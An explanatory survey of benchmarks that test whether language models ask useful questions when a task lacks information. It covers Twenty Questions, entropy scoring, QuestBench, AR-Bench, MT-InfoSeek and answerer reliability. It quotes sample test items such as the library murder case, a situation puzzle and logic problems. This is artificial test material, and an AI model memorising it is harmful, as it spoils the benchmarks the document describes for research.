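# Testing whether language models ask informative questions when a task is missing information

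## What a test of question-asking measures

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Most tests of these models provide all the information needed to solve a problem and then check the answer. A smaller group of tests leaves out some of that information. The model asks questions of a person or program that has the rest, then gives its answer after several exchanges. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a model can identify what information it is missing and then obtain it.

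Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, called the two situations passive and active reasoning, and later work has adopted the terms. Passive reasoning starts from complete information. Their example is the arithmetic game 24, in which a player combines 3, 8, 4 and 6 to make 24 and needs no other information. Active reasoning starts from partial information, and the solver has to get the rest by interacting with an outside source. A travel agent with only a rough outline of a trip cannot plan it until the client gives a budget, preferences and the time available. A doctor has to ask about symptoms and look at examination results before making a diagnosis.

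The doctor's case also shows why the first kind of test cannot replace the second. A written exam question that lists the patient's age, symptoms and blood results measures whether a candidate can reach a diagnosis from those findings, but not whether the candidate would have thought to ask for them if the patient had mentioned only a stomach ache. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, point out that clinical medicine calls this problem the "inference gap", meaning the gap between what a doctor knows at the point of care and the evidence needed for a decision about that particular patient. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) argues more generally that most existing tests of language models leave a model little room to decide what evidence to seek.

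### One episode, from clue to score

In an example adapted from Huang and colleagues, a model has to identify an animal, and the opening clue is that the animal can swim. The candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. The task is underspecified, meaning that the stated information leaves more than one answer possible. The model being tested is the asker. The answerer, which may be a simple program, a second language model or a person, knows the hidden target (here, the turtle) and replies to the asker's questions. A turn budget limits the number of exchanges before the asker must answer. The traditional parlour game allows 20 questions, and Zhou and colleagues allowed 25 rounds.

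The asker begins with "Does it have gills?" The reply is no, which rules out the shark. It then asks whether the animal lays eggs, and the reply is yes, which rules out the dolphin. Finally, it asks whether the animal has feathers, and the reply is no, which rules out the penguin. Only the turtle remains, so the asker stops and answers "turtle".

An examiner can now score both the asker's last answer and its questions. The answer counts towards final accuracy, the share of tasks in which the last answer is correct. For a process score, the examiner grades the questions or the information they obtained. A simple way to do this is to check whether the replies left only one possible answer, as they did here.

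The two scores often agree, but they can differ. If the asker had stopped after its second question, with the penguin and the turtle both still possible, and guessed "turtle", it would have received full marks for final accuracy by luck. If it had asked all three questions and then answered "penguin", it would have received none, even though it had found out everything it needed and had only mishandled the last reply.

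A model with no skill at asking questions can still get a respectable final score, because it can often guess the right answer, either by luck or from what it knows. Huang and colleagues used MediQ, a test that turns medical exam cases into consultations. They gave Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, only the opening information and told it not to ask anything. Across three sets of cases, it still picked the right option 58 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 91 per cent when it had the full record.

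A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have asked poor questions or made poor use of the replies. Most of the difficulty in this area of research lies in telling these two faults apart. They need different remedies. A model that asks poor questions needs to get better at deciding what to look for, while one that makes poor use of the replies would go wrong even if somebody else did the asking.

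### Counting uncertainty in bits

Some questions are more useful than others, even when every reply is truthful. The asker in the animal game ruled out one animal at a time. It could have opened with "Is it a bird or a mammal?", which splits the four candidates into two pairs, and then identified the animal with a second question.

Researchers put a number on this difference with entropy, the amount of uncertainty about the hidden target. For N equally likely candidates the formula, as Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, apply it to a guessing game, is

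H = log₂ N

and the unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Eight equally likely candidates carry 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A question that divides the eight into four and four leaves four candidates whichever way the reply goes, so the entropy drops to 2 bits. A second even split brings it to 1 bit and a third to zero. The fall in entropy after a reply is the question's information gain, and each of these questions gains exactly 1 bit.

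Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, illustrate this with eight objects, half of them weapons and half of them fruit. "Is it a weapon?" gets a no and leaves four. "Is it sweet?" gets a yes and leaves two. "Is it the watermelon?" gets a no, and only the mulberry is left. Now compare an asker that opens with the watermelon. One time in eight it wins at once. The other seven times it still has seven candidates and 2.81 bits of uncertainty, having gained only 0.19. Averaged over the two replies, the opening gains about 0.54 bits, a little over half of what an even split gains. (This kind of average, worked out before the reply arrives, is the question's expected information gain.)

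A budget of twenty questions is generous, because twenty yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates can separate more than a million of them. Pedrozo and colleagues hide one of only 40 large cities. The initial uncertainty is 5.32 bits, so guaranteeing success takes at least six yes-or-no questions.

All of this assumes that the candidates are equally likely, which is seldom true in practice. When some are likelier than others, a direct guess can be a good question if the asker has reason to think it is right. *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015) asked people to find out why a man was late for work, given ten possible causes. When one cause accounted for a quarter of his late arrivals, asking about it directly would gain 0.81 bits on average, more than the 0.72 bits from a question that separates two of ten equally likely causes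 from the other eight.

### Missing facts and ambiguous wording

The animal task has a clear goal, but many requests don't make clear what the user wants. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2024), in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant to "Get Meshugga". The user might mean the band Meshuggah or a set of stories with a similar title. If they mean the band, they might want its music or information about it.

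Huang and colleagues distinguish the two problems by where the uncertainty lies. An ambiguous request has more than one interpretation, so the assistant doesn't know which one the user intends. An underspecified request states its problem clearly but leaves out a fact about the case. Both call for a question, but a model can notice the need for one more easily when the request is ambiguous, because the competing interpretations are present in the wording. A missing fact isn't visible in this way, and a model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer confidently without showing that it has done so.

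Papers define "underspecified" differently. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks for software agents, makes nearly the same distinction, calling a request underspecified if nobody could complete it without the missing information. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies the word to any request without enough context to determine a single interpretation, which includes requests with unclear intent. Zhou and colleagues count clarifying ambiguous queries as one branch of active reasoning.

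Tests with ambiguous wording measure something different from tests with missing facts. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognised ambiguity in a question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when simply given the question. This shows how models respond to unclear wording, but it is weak evidence of how well the same models would choose questions if they knew a fact was missing and had twenty turns to find it. Tests with missing facts can also be scored more reliably, because the examiner knows which fact was removed.

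### From a children's game to a test for language models

*Chatbots as Problem Solvers* (Noever and McKee, 2023) cites a short 1882 treatise on Twenty Questions and psychological studies of the game from 1952 and 1953. The study that shaped later work came in 1966, when Mosher and Hornsby watched children play it. As Ruggeri and Lombrozo recount, they also gave children aged 6 to 11 an open-ended version, with no list of candidates. The children had to find out why a man's car had gone off the road and hit a tree. The answer was that it had been raining and the car had skidded on a curve. Younger children tended to ask what Mosher and Hornsby called hypothesis-scanning questions, which test one explanation at a time, such as whether an animal had run across the road. Older children asked more constraint-seeking questions, which cover many explanations at once, such as whether the weather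 had something to do with it. One child described the method as a way "to eliminate big things quickly", grouping the possible causes "smaller and smaller till I get to the point".

Language models first played Twenty Questions as the answerer. *Is It Smaller Than a Tennis Ball?*, by De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, tested whether models knew enough about the world to give correct yes-or-no replies. In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) had Google's LaMDA play both sides, and it solved 29 per cent of the tasks. A few months later, Noever and McKee reported 94 per cent for ChatGPT, but over only sixteen games, and in six of those ChatGPT answered questions instead of asking them. None of these experiments measured how much each question contributed.

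Bertolazzi and colleagues measured how informative the questions were when the 2023 version of ChatGPT played 90 games with eight candidates each, keeping only the games that ended in success. An asker that always halves the set needs 3.5 questions on average, and one that names the candidates in turn needs 4. ChatGPT averaged 7.24. Its first question was close to the best available, but the later ones were worse than naming candidates one by one. When the researchers told it to write out the remaining candidates before each question, the average fell to 6.4 and the questions became more informative. Some of the poor questions therefore seem to have come from losing track of which candidates earlier replies had ruled out. This makes poor question-asking and poor tracking harder to separate than the animal example suggests.

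Zhang and colleagues removed the list of candidates, so the asker had to think of the possibilities itself. GPT-4, the best model they tried, identified 31 per cent of everyday things and 50 per cent of celebrities within twenty turns, and still beat human players by a wide margin. AR-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues built in 2025, used murder cases, riddles and secret numbers rather than objects to name, and scored the questioning as well as the final answer. GPT-4o found the secret number in 35 per cent of games. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the figures are of historical interest. *QuestBench* (2025) instead reduced the task to a single missing fact, so it scored only whether the model picked the right question.

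Tests became more numerous and varied in 2026. *Query Your Way Out* (2026) has models identify a concept by asking multiple-choice questions; the best performer, GPT-5 (2025), succeeded 33.4 per cent of the time. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), the model must reason about a picture it never sees by questioning an image-reading model, whose replies may be wrong. In *Re-Search* (2026), the hidden target is the idea behind a research paper.

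Huang and colleagues' own test, MT-InfoSeek, covers 5,251 problems, from school mathematics to gene regulation. It most directly addresses whether models fail because they ask poor questions or because they make poor use of the answers, and it found evidence of both. On logic problems, models answered correctly once the researchers supplied the missing values, so the failures there came from the questions. In Twenty Questions, the researchers gave the same finished dialogues to several models, and some named the target far more reliably than others.

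## How the tasks hide information

Test designers hide information from the asker in four main ways. They draw a target from a list, write a hidden story or code, delete facts from a solvable problem, or withhold part of a complete record. The choice determines how precisely an examiner can later identify the questions the asker needed to ask.

### A target from a list

Twenty Questions takes the least preparation, because the examiner only has to pick an item and explain the rules. Huang and colleagues use one pool of 27 animals, 21 places, 26 foods and 37 objects, and a second pool of 200 things. If the target is a rabbit, a good game might begin with "Is it a living thing?" and go on to "Is it a mammal?"

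In this version of the game, the asker never sees the pool of candidates. The examiner keeps a list, with 405 candidates for the mixed pool, and uses it after the game to estimate how far each question narrowed the possibilities. The estimate is approximate because the asker can ask about things that aren't on the list. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving ChatGPT its eight candidates at the start, but that makes the game smaller and more artificial. The final answer is easy to mark in both versions, but neither is very realistic, because people who need help from an assistant rarely want it to guess a noun they have in mind.

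### A hidden story or code

AR-Bench, the set of 6,040 puzzles by Zhou and colleagues, includes a code-breaking game as well as two kinds of story. In the game, the asker must find a four-digit number with no repeated digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, or 12.3 bits of uncertainty. Each guess is also a question, and the reply gives the number of correct digits in the right place and the number in the wrong place. If the secret is 4271 and the asker tries 1234, the reply is one in the right place (the 2) and two in the wrong place (the 1 and the 4). There are 14 possible replies, so a well-chosen guess can gain more than one bit. A short program can generate these puzzles and answer the guesses without error.

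Stories are harder to produce. GPT-4o wrote all of them, and people checked the results. For a detective case, GPT-4o first invents a victim, a weapon and five suspects. The murderer has a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon. The innocent suspects each lack at least one of the three, and one of them has no connection with the crime. GPT-4o then adds supporting detail to each point. For example, a suspect whose motive is inheritance might also have a history of debts. It also adds witness evidence and a timetable of the day for each suspect, and turns the timetables into first-person accounts.

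In one published case, somebody has killed the historian Jonathan Reed in a library with a brass candlestick. The asker gets these facts and a few lines about each suspect, but not the suspects' own accounts. In the archaeologist Evelyn Carter's account, she quarrels with Reed, strikes him at 4.30 p.m. and flees. In the librarian's account, Carter leaves at 4.45, visibly upset. The unconnected suspect has no account, only an instruction to sow confusion and attract suspicion.

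The checkers confirmed that each murderer had all three attributes and that nobody else did. They seem to have checked the timetables less strictly. The opening of the Reed case puts the murder in the evening, but Carter's account puts it in the afternoon, and three suspects each describe meeting Reed at three o'clock without mentioning the others. Zhou and colleagues list questions about irrelevant periods of the day among the models' typical errors, but in a case like this one, the puzzle's inconsistent times may be partly responsible.

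The other stories are situation puzzles, in which a short and apparently impossible scene has a hidden explanation. GPT-4o writes the scene, then repeatedly identifies what needs explaining and invents an explanation, building a tree of facts. Questions drawn from this tree are later used to calculate the process score. In one puzzle, a family receives a letter from a man who was declared dead and buried months ago. He had in fact faked his death to escape rival criminals and the police, and wrote from a remote island to reassure his family.

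The checkers made sure that each explanation accounted for the scene and didn't contradict itself. But other explanations, such as a letter lost in the post for months, can pass the same check. The asker has to find the explanation that GPT-4o wrote, so scoring the final answer is less certain than scoring a number or a murderer's name.

*Interactive Benchmarks* instead uses 46 situation puzzles that members of puzzle-solving associations chose from a larger collection. They kept a puzzle only if its opening gave too little information to solve it without asking questions and its explanation was detailed enough to determine the right reply to a question.

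### One fact deleted from a solvable problem

*QuestBench* uses problems with explicit rules, so it's possible to list exactly which facts a solver needs, which can't be done for a story. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver must find how many are left. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁, and the solver knows that x₁, the number eaten, is 1. The only question that helps is how many eggs Janet had at the start, which is x₀.

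Each problem lacks at most one fact, and the asker picks a question from a list of options. There are four types of task:

- Logic problems give rules about an imaginary person called Alice and ask whether she has some property.
- Planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks when the starting position is only partly known. Some need no question, and "No questions needed" is then the right choice.
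- Word problems come from school mathematics, with one necessary number taken out.
- Equation problems are the same school problems in symbols.

In a logic problem, the missing information can be a single fact. An example by Huang and colleagues has three rules: if Alice is smart she is jittery, if she is jittery and worried she is pleasant, and if she is pleasant she is worried. The asker knows that Alice is smart and must find out whether she is pleasant, so it should ask whether she is worried. If she is, the first two rules make her pleasant, and if she isn't, the third rule means she isn't pleasant. To find such cases, *QuestBench* searched backwards from the target for sets of facts that would make it true and sets that would make it false. Where a set of each kind differed in one fact, it deleted that fact and checked that the rest no longer settled the target.

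In 2025 the strongest models did well on the mathematics problems and badly on the logic and planning problems. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a right question for 98 per cent of the equations and 91 per cent of the word problems, but for only 50 per cent of the logic problems and 42 per cent of the planning problems. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached 47 per cent on planning. The right questions could be found, since a plain search program that looked ten steps deep reached 99.8 per cent on logic and 94 per cent on planning.

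To test whether the models scored poorly because they couldn't do the underlying reasoning, the researchers put the missing fact back and kept only the problems for which a model could solve at least one complete version. On planning, Gemini's score rose from 47 to 54 per cent, so it still chose badly on nearly half of the problems it could solve. Scores on logic hardly changed.

The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks. The answer to a complete logic problem is either true or false, so a guess is right half the time, and many problems had several complete versions. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that found the right question in about one in a thousand problems, still passed the filter on 1,101 of 1,150. Huang and colleagues later found that models solved their logic problems once they had all the missing values, which is stronger evidence for the same point.

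### Several facts deleted at once

A problem missing several facts becomes a problem missing one fact once the asker has obtained the others, so *QuestBench* treats its scores as an upper limit on how well a model could do when several facts are missing. MT-InfoSeek, the suite by Huang and colleagues, tests these harder problems directly, with up to four facts missing.

Some facts are useful only in combination, so repeating the procedure isn't enough when deleting more of them. Suppose two switches control a lamp, which is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match. You need both positions to work out whether the lamp is on, and knowing only one doesn't help. A test designer who looked for useful facts one at a time would miss both.

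Huang and colleagues therefore define what is missing in terms of sets. The *feasible space* contains every complete description of the situation that fits the rules and the known facts. In the animal game, after the clue that the animal can swim, it includes a penguin with feathers but no penguin with gills. The target is known once every description left in the feasible space agrees on it. A *sufficient set* is a set of unknown variables whose values are certain to settle the target, whatever those values turn out to be. If Ω is the feasible space and Y(ω) is the target in the description ω, then a set S is sufficient when

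for all ω₁ and ω₂ in Ω: if ω₁ and ω₂ agree on every variable in S, then Y(ω₁) = Y(ω₂).

A *minimal sufficient set* is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size. That size is *k*, the degree of underspecification.

In the animal game, the asker may ask about gills, eggs and feathers to tell the shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle apart. Two of these traits are not always enough. Gills and eggs can leave the penguin and the turtle as possibilities, gills and feathers can leave the dolphin and the turtle, and eggs and feathers can leave the shark and one other animal. All three traits always identify the animal, so k = 3. This is the worst case, so a particular animal may need fewer replies.

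| Hidden animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers | Fewest replies that settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | some species | no | 1 (gills) |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | 1 (feathers) |
| Dolphin | no | no | no | 2 (gills, eggs) |
| Turtle | no | yes | no | 3 |

The shark needs only one reply because no other candidate has gills. The penguin also needs only one, since a yes to feathers rules out every other candidate. Huang and colleagues give it as their example of an animal that needs all three, which is true if the asker goes through gills, eggs and feathers in that order but doesn't fit their own definition. The turtle does need all three. The asker can't plan its questions around these differences because it doesn't know which animal it is looking for.

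The value of k also depends on what the asker may ask about. If the list included being warm-blooded and having a dorsal fin, those two traits would separate all four animals and k would fall to 2. This is why Huang and colleagues don't assign a k to ordinary Twenty Questions, where the asker can ask anything.

The program builds a logic problem by taking one that already lacks k − 1 facts and deleting another. It then tries every combination of values for the missing facts and discards the combinations that the rules forbid. It keeps the problem only if every remaining combination determines the target, each missing fact affects the target in at least one case, and no set of k − 1 facts would be enough to determine it.

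For biology, Huang and colleagues used 38 published models of gene regulation, in which genes switch one another on and off. They hid the starting state of up to four genes and asked which state the network would settle into. For medicine, they copied 59 diagnostic decision trees from textbooks and guidelines and hid the last few findings on a path through each tree. In one example, a patient has arm pain that is worst in the hand. The fingers don't change colour in the cold, but they click or catch when they bend, which points to trigger finger. The language model has to choose from a menu that includes irrelevant questions from other guidelines, and it never sees the tree, so it has to rely on its own medical knowledge.

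Huang and colleagues made mathematics problems by deleting more numbers from the equations in QuestBench. Recent models solved these reliably, so the researchers generated 524 harder ones, with longer chains of calculation and whole blocks of irrelevant arithmetic. The easy problems still make up 2,956 of the suite's 5,251, so an average over the whole suite would make the models look better than they are. The logic problems are still hard. When models as recent as GPT-5 had to name the missing facts in advance, without being told how many there were, none got the exact set right more than 40 per cent of the time with two facts missing, or 20 per cent with three.

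This method gives the most certain scoring, but its tasks are less realistic. Except in the free-form Twenty Questions games, the asker chooses from a fixed list of variables. The tasks treat every question as equally expensive, whereas a biopsy costs more than a blood test. The missing information is also always available, which isn't true of many real problems. In the logic and gene tasks, the instructions state that the asker has insufficient information, so these tasks don't test whether a model would notice that itself.

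### Facts withheld from a complete record

The remaining approach starts from a realistic case and shows the asker only part of it. MediQ and *LHAW* work this way, as does *Interactive Benchmarks* in its web design task. In that task, an image-reading model writes a deliberately incomplete description of a screenshot of a web page, which becomes the user's request. The asker has to reproduce the page. In each of 20 rounds, it submits a version and asks one yes-or-no question about how that version compares with the original.

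In these tests, information is usually missing from the first message. In *HiL Bench*, which covers software engineering and database queries, the model encounters obstacles such as missing information or contradictory instructions only as it works, which is closer to how an engineer discovers that a specification is incomplete. People have confirmed that each obstacle is real.

The examiner knows what the record contains but can't prove which parts the asker needed. If a case lists ten findings, an experienced doctor might reach the right diagnosis from two of them, or from a different two. A decision tree like those in MT-InfoSeek removes this doubt by defining one correct path, but it leaves out other ways a doctor might have reached the diagnosis.

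### Checking that the asker needs to ask

A test of question-asking is of little use if a model can pass it without asking anything. The usual check is a no-question baseline, the accuracy a model reaches from the opening information alone. On MediQ, the 30-billion-parameter model's baseline was roughly 60 to 70 per cent, so good questions could add only 22 to 28 percentage points. Little of that baseline was luck, because when Huang and colleagues ran every case four times, the model chose the right option at least twice in 61 to 74 per cent of them. Much of the information the test was meant to hide was evidently available from the opening, the answer options and the model's general knowledge.

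The 46 situation puzzles in *Interactive Benchmarks* give the opposite result. Six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-flash, solved none of the puzzles when they had to explain each scene without interaction. With 20 rounds of interaction, Gemini-3-flash solved 14 and Qwen3-max solved two. The comparison somewhat favors interaction, because the models could attempt several explanations with it and only one without it. Even so, the score of zero leaves little doubt that the openings reveal almost nothing about the solutions.

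The web-design task does much worse on this check. Grok-4.1-fast scored 53.2 after one round and 57.1 after all 20. Kimi-k2 went from 48.9 to 49.0. Nearly all of the final score comes from building a plausible page from the first description, so the final score is a poor measure of how well a model asks questions.

Each of AR-Bench's detective cases has five suspects, so guessing at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the two smallest Qwen models scored 19 and 12 per cent, no better than chance.

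To control for guessing, MT-InfoSeek by Huang and colleagues repeats a problem with each of its possible targets while keeping the opening the same. For example, Alice turns out to be pleasant in one version and not in the other. A model that always gives the likeliest answer is right in only one version of each problem, so it gains nothing from knowing which answer is common. Based on the numbers of problems and versions, one fixed guess per problem would still score 50 per cent on logic, about 34 per cent on gene regulation and about 23 per cent on medicine. The mathematics problems have only one version each, but a guess at a number is seldom right. The benchmark also records final sufficiency, meaning whether the information obtained by the end settles the answer, to distinguish lucky guesses from supported answers.

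### Puzzles the model has seen before

A model may also know a puzzle from its training data. If it recognises the scene about the dead man's letter, it can ask one or two questions it doesn't need and then recite the solution. Zhou and colleagues generated new stories partly to prevent this. The zero baseline for the 46 situation puzzles is also some evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised a solution should have been able to give it straight away.

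Models may have memorised published puzzles. *CresOWLve* (2026), a test of creative problem-solving, includes a quiz to detect this. Its designers made three slightly reworded copies of each question and asked Gemini-3.1-Pro to pick out the original. They first ran the quiz without the original to see which positions in the list the model tended to choose, then put the original in a position it tended to avoid. The results suggested that the model had probably seen the questions in training.

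A quiz like this can mislead because an original may read better than its reworded copies. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic knowledge in language models, tested for this by running the quiz on 200 published descriptions of places and 200 unpublished ones. GPT-6 Luna picked the original 26.1 per cent of the time for the published texts and 26.0 per cent for the unpublished ones, where chance is 25 per cent. The second model, Jev-1.14, did slightly better on the unpublished texts, which it couldn't have seen. A score above chance therefore shows memorisation only if it is also above the score on unpublished text.

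When a task is made by deleting facts from a well-known problem, a model might remember those facts. QuestBench's school mathematics problems carry this risk because they come from GSM8K, one of the most widely used public sets. MediQ's exam cases carry a similar risk, and recall could explain part of the high baseline score that models get without asking questions. Problems generated from scratch are safer until somebody publishes them with their solutions. Games with a secret number stay safe even then, because every game opens the same way and there is nothing to recognise.

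## The answerer and its errors

Everything an asker learns during a test comes from the answerer. If the answerer gives a false reply or reveals something the asker didn't ask about, the scores change even though the asker's skill hasn't. Mistakes are hardest to find in the answerers that can reply most freely.

### From short programs to people

The simplest answerer is a rule-based function, a short program that looks up or calculates each reply. AR-Bench's number game and MT-InfoSeek's mathematics, logic and gene tasks all use one. The program's replies are correct by construction, but it can only handle questions in a predefined form, such as a four-digit guess or the name of a variable.

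A truthful program may have more than one valid reply to a question. Suppose Alice is pleasant if and only if she is worried or rich, and the hidden target is that she is pleasant. The asker asks whether she is worried. If the program replies "yes", the asker can conclude that she is pleasant. "No" is also valid, provided she is rich, but the asker still can't tell whether she is pleasant. Huang and colleagues therefore built three versions of their program. The cooperative version picks the reply that reduces uncertainty most, and the adversarial version picks the one that keeps the most outcomes possible. The random version picks any valid reply and sometimes says "not sure".

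The main experiments used the adversarial version, so that a model couldn't do well merely because the replies were generous. A follow-up experiment tested four models on the gene tasks with the other two versions, cooperative and random. All four did best with the cooperative answerer. But as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, the share of games in which the models obtained enough information still fell by 25 to 39 percentage points with the cooperative answerer and by 30 to 42 points with the random one. So an unhelpful answerer can't explain why models struggle when several facts are missing.

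Questions in ordinary language need an answerer that understands them, usually a second language model that holds the hidden facts. In AR-Bench's situation puzzles, Zhou and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B, choosing an open model so that others could reproduce the results. In *Re-Search*, the answerer reads a whole research paper and replies to questions about its main idea. The answerer in MT-InfoSeek's medical task only decides whether the asker's question matches one of the findings on the diagnostic path.

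Besides the facts, some tests give the language model a character to play, such as a murder suspect or a customer who wants to change a flight. These simulated users are common in tests of agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

Researchers seldom use people as answerers because people are slow and expensive. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 people to play a version of Battleship in pairs. One player, the Captain, searches for ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board and can fire at a square or ask a question. The other player, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers the Captain's questions.

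### What each kind of reply gives away

The Spotter may only say yes or no. In earlier versions of the task, a player could in principle ask "What are the coordinates of all the ships?", and one truthful reply would have ended the search. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the Captain has to choose questions carefully. *Re-Search* also allows "unknown", which raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A question reaches that maximum only if all three replies are equally likely.

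An answerer limited to two replies has to mislead the asker when neither fits. It is hard to say, for example, whether a Christmas tree is a living thing. Twenty Questions in MT-InfoSeek allows the answerer to "pass" on such questions. A pass still narrows the possibilities, because the question must have no clear answer for the target, which rules out both a dog and a hammer. Huang and colleagues found that later questions tended to be more borderline, and that several of the stronger models remained competitive despite asking many borderline questions.

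Situation puzzles can also allow "both" or "irrelevant" as answers. "Irrelevant" can reveal more than "no". In the puzzle about the dead man's letter, an asker who wanted to know if it was raining would hear "irrelevant" and could stop asking about the weather, whereas "no" would leave open the possibility of snow. An answerer that says "not sure" whenever it is in doubt avoids false replies but can leave a good question without a useful answer.

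Free-text answers can reveal the most and are the hardest to control. A suspect asked where he was at four o'clock may also say whom he saw at five, giving the asker information it didn't ask for. Free text also makes failures harder to explain. As Huang and colleagues point out, the asker may have asked the wrong question, or the answer may have been uninformative or unrelated to any of the missing facts.

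### How often answerers are wrong

Grand and colleagues took 931 yes-or-no questions from their human games and worked out the correct answer to each by hand. The human Spotters had answered 92.5 per cent of them correctly. When 15 language models answered the same questions directly, their accuracy ranged from 52.5 per cent, barely better than chance, to 92.8 per cent.

The models did worse on questions that depend on context, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", where "it" is a ship from earlier in the conversation. People were almost as accurate on these questions (91.9 per cent) as on the others (92.8 per cent), but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.8 to 60.4 per cent and Llama-4-Scout's from 68.0 to 54.0 per cent.

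Accuracy rose by 14.7 points on average when the models reasoned step by step and wrote a short program to check the board. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 75.2 to 90.9 per cent. A language model can therefore be made more reliable, somewhat like a rule-based function, if the hidden facts are in a form that a program can read, such as a board rather than a murder story.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but questions that depend on context remain a problem for test designers. In *Re-Search*, the answerer sees each question without the earlier ones. This prevents a mistake from carrying over into later replies, but the asker has to state every question in full.

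Two tests from 2026 compared newer answerers with people. Before choosing an answerer, the *Re-Search* team tried three models on 795 answers that people had labelled. Huang and colleagues had one annotator answer 300 questions from Twenty Questions without seeing the models' replies. The last column of the table gives each model's chance of matching people on twenty replies in a row if its errors were independent.

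| Test | Answerer | Agreement with people | Chance of twenty matching replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Twenty Questions | GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues, Twenty Questions | GPT-5-mini | 94.7% | 33% |
| *Re-Search* | Gemma-4-31B | 94.0% | 29% |
| Huang and colleagues, Twenty Questions | Qwen3-30B | 92.0% | 19% |
| *Re-Search* | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2% | 5% |
| *Re-Search* | Qwen3.6-35B | 78.4% | under 1% |

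An answerer that is right 96 per cent of the time gets twenty replies right with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, so more than half of twenty-question games would contain at least one error. The human Spotters, at 92.5 per cent, would get through twenty questions without a mistake only about one time in five.

These figures probably overstate the damage, because most disagreements don't involve an outright false answer. When asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, Qwen3-30B said yes, while the annotator and the other two models passed. Disagreements between a definite answer and a pass were the most common kind in MT-InfoSeek. In *Re-Search*, Gemma confused yes with no in only 1.1 per cent of its answers. At that rate, a game of twenty questions has an 80 per cent chance of containing no such error. But *Re-Search* allows a hundred questions, and the chance of no such error in a game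 of that length is only about a third.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. When Huang and colleagues put the same Twenty Questions question to an answerer three times, all three replies matched in 92 to 96 per cent of cases. An awkward question can therefore produce the same mistake each time it is asked. If mistakes cluster in games with awkward targets, more games will be free of errors than the table suggests, and the affected games will contain several.

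Huang and colleagues tested whether false replies were causing the failures in Twenty Questions. They examined 1,669 replies from GPT-5-mini, all to questions on which two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, agreed on a definite yes or no. GPT-5-mini gave the same reply 99.9 per cent of the time, and 110 of the 111 games contained no identifiable error. The asker still failed in 72 per cent of games, so false replies to clear questions can't be the main cause. The check is weaker evidence about borderline questions, because it left out any question on which the two stronger models disagreed or didn't give a definite answer.

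The medical answerer was less reliable. In a manual check of 200 replies, 7 per cent were clear mismatches and another 5 per cent were debatable. Its usual mistake was to match a question to a related finding. When asked about the type of hair loss, for instance, it answered whether the hair loss had lasted less than a year. The asker then receives a fact it didn't request, which may help or confuse it. Clear mismatches made up 9 per cent of the replies to Qwen3-30B and 5 per cent of those to GPT-5. The sample is too small to establish a real difference, but if there is one, the two askers aren't getting equally reliable answers.

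### Why a false reply can penalise a good asker

Suppose the hidden target in the animal game is the turtle. After ruling out the shark, the asker asks whether the animal lays eggs, and the answerer wrongly says no. That rules out the turtle and the penguin, so the asker answers "dolphin", the only animal left. This counts as a failure in final accuracy, although the asker chose good questions and reasoned correctly.

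A less careful asker might have ignored the reply about eggs and guessed "turtle". False replies do the most harm to askers that follow the evidence strictly, so they can narrow or even reverse the gap between good and bad askers. An asker can check a surprising reply with a second question, such as whether the animal is a reptile. But this uses a turn, and a process score calculated as if every reply were true will count the check as wasted.

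### Answerers that are unhelpful on purpose

AR-Bench's detective cases include suspects whose role is to disrupt the investigation. Zhou and colleagues wanted to simulate an interrogation, and the task would be pointless if the murderer confessed at the first question. Real people also lie, forget and change the subject, so an asker that can only work with honest witnesses is of limited use.

The asker has a fair chance of detecting a planned lie, unlike an answerer's mistake. The detective can compare one suspect's account with the others', whereas in Twenty Questions there is only one source, and the rules imply that it tells the truth. But a language model plays the liars in the detective cases too, so when a suspect contradicts the written story, the examiner has to work out whether the model was playing its part or had lost track of the facts. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem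 with their adversarial program, which is as unhelpful as possible but never gives a reply that conflicts with the hidden target.

### Simulated users who invent details

A simulated user can cause problems even when it is not meant to deceive anyone. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 web tasks and had GPT-5.6-terra play 44 people who might ask for them, including students and retired people. The simulated user rewrites the task as a request in its own words. The agent sees only this request but can ask up to five questions.

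The instructions tell the simulated user to answer truthfully according to the original task or, if the task doesn't settle the question, to answer as that person plausibly would. The simulated user is therefore expected to invent some details. Across 609 questions, 78 per cent of the replies added details that were absent from the task, and 9 per cent conflicted with it.

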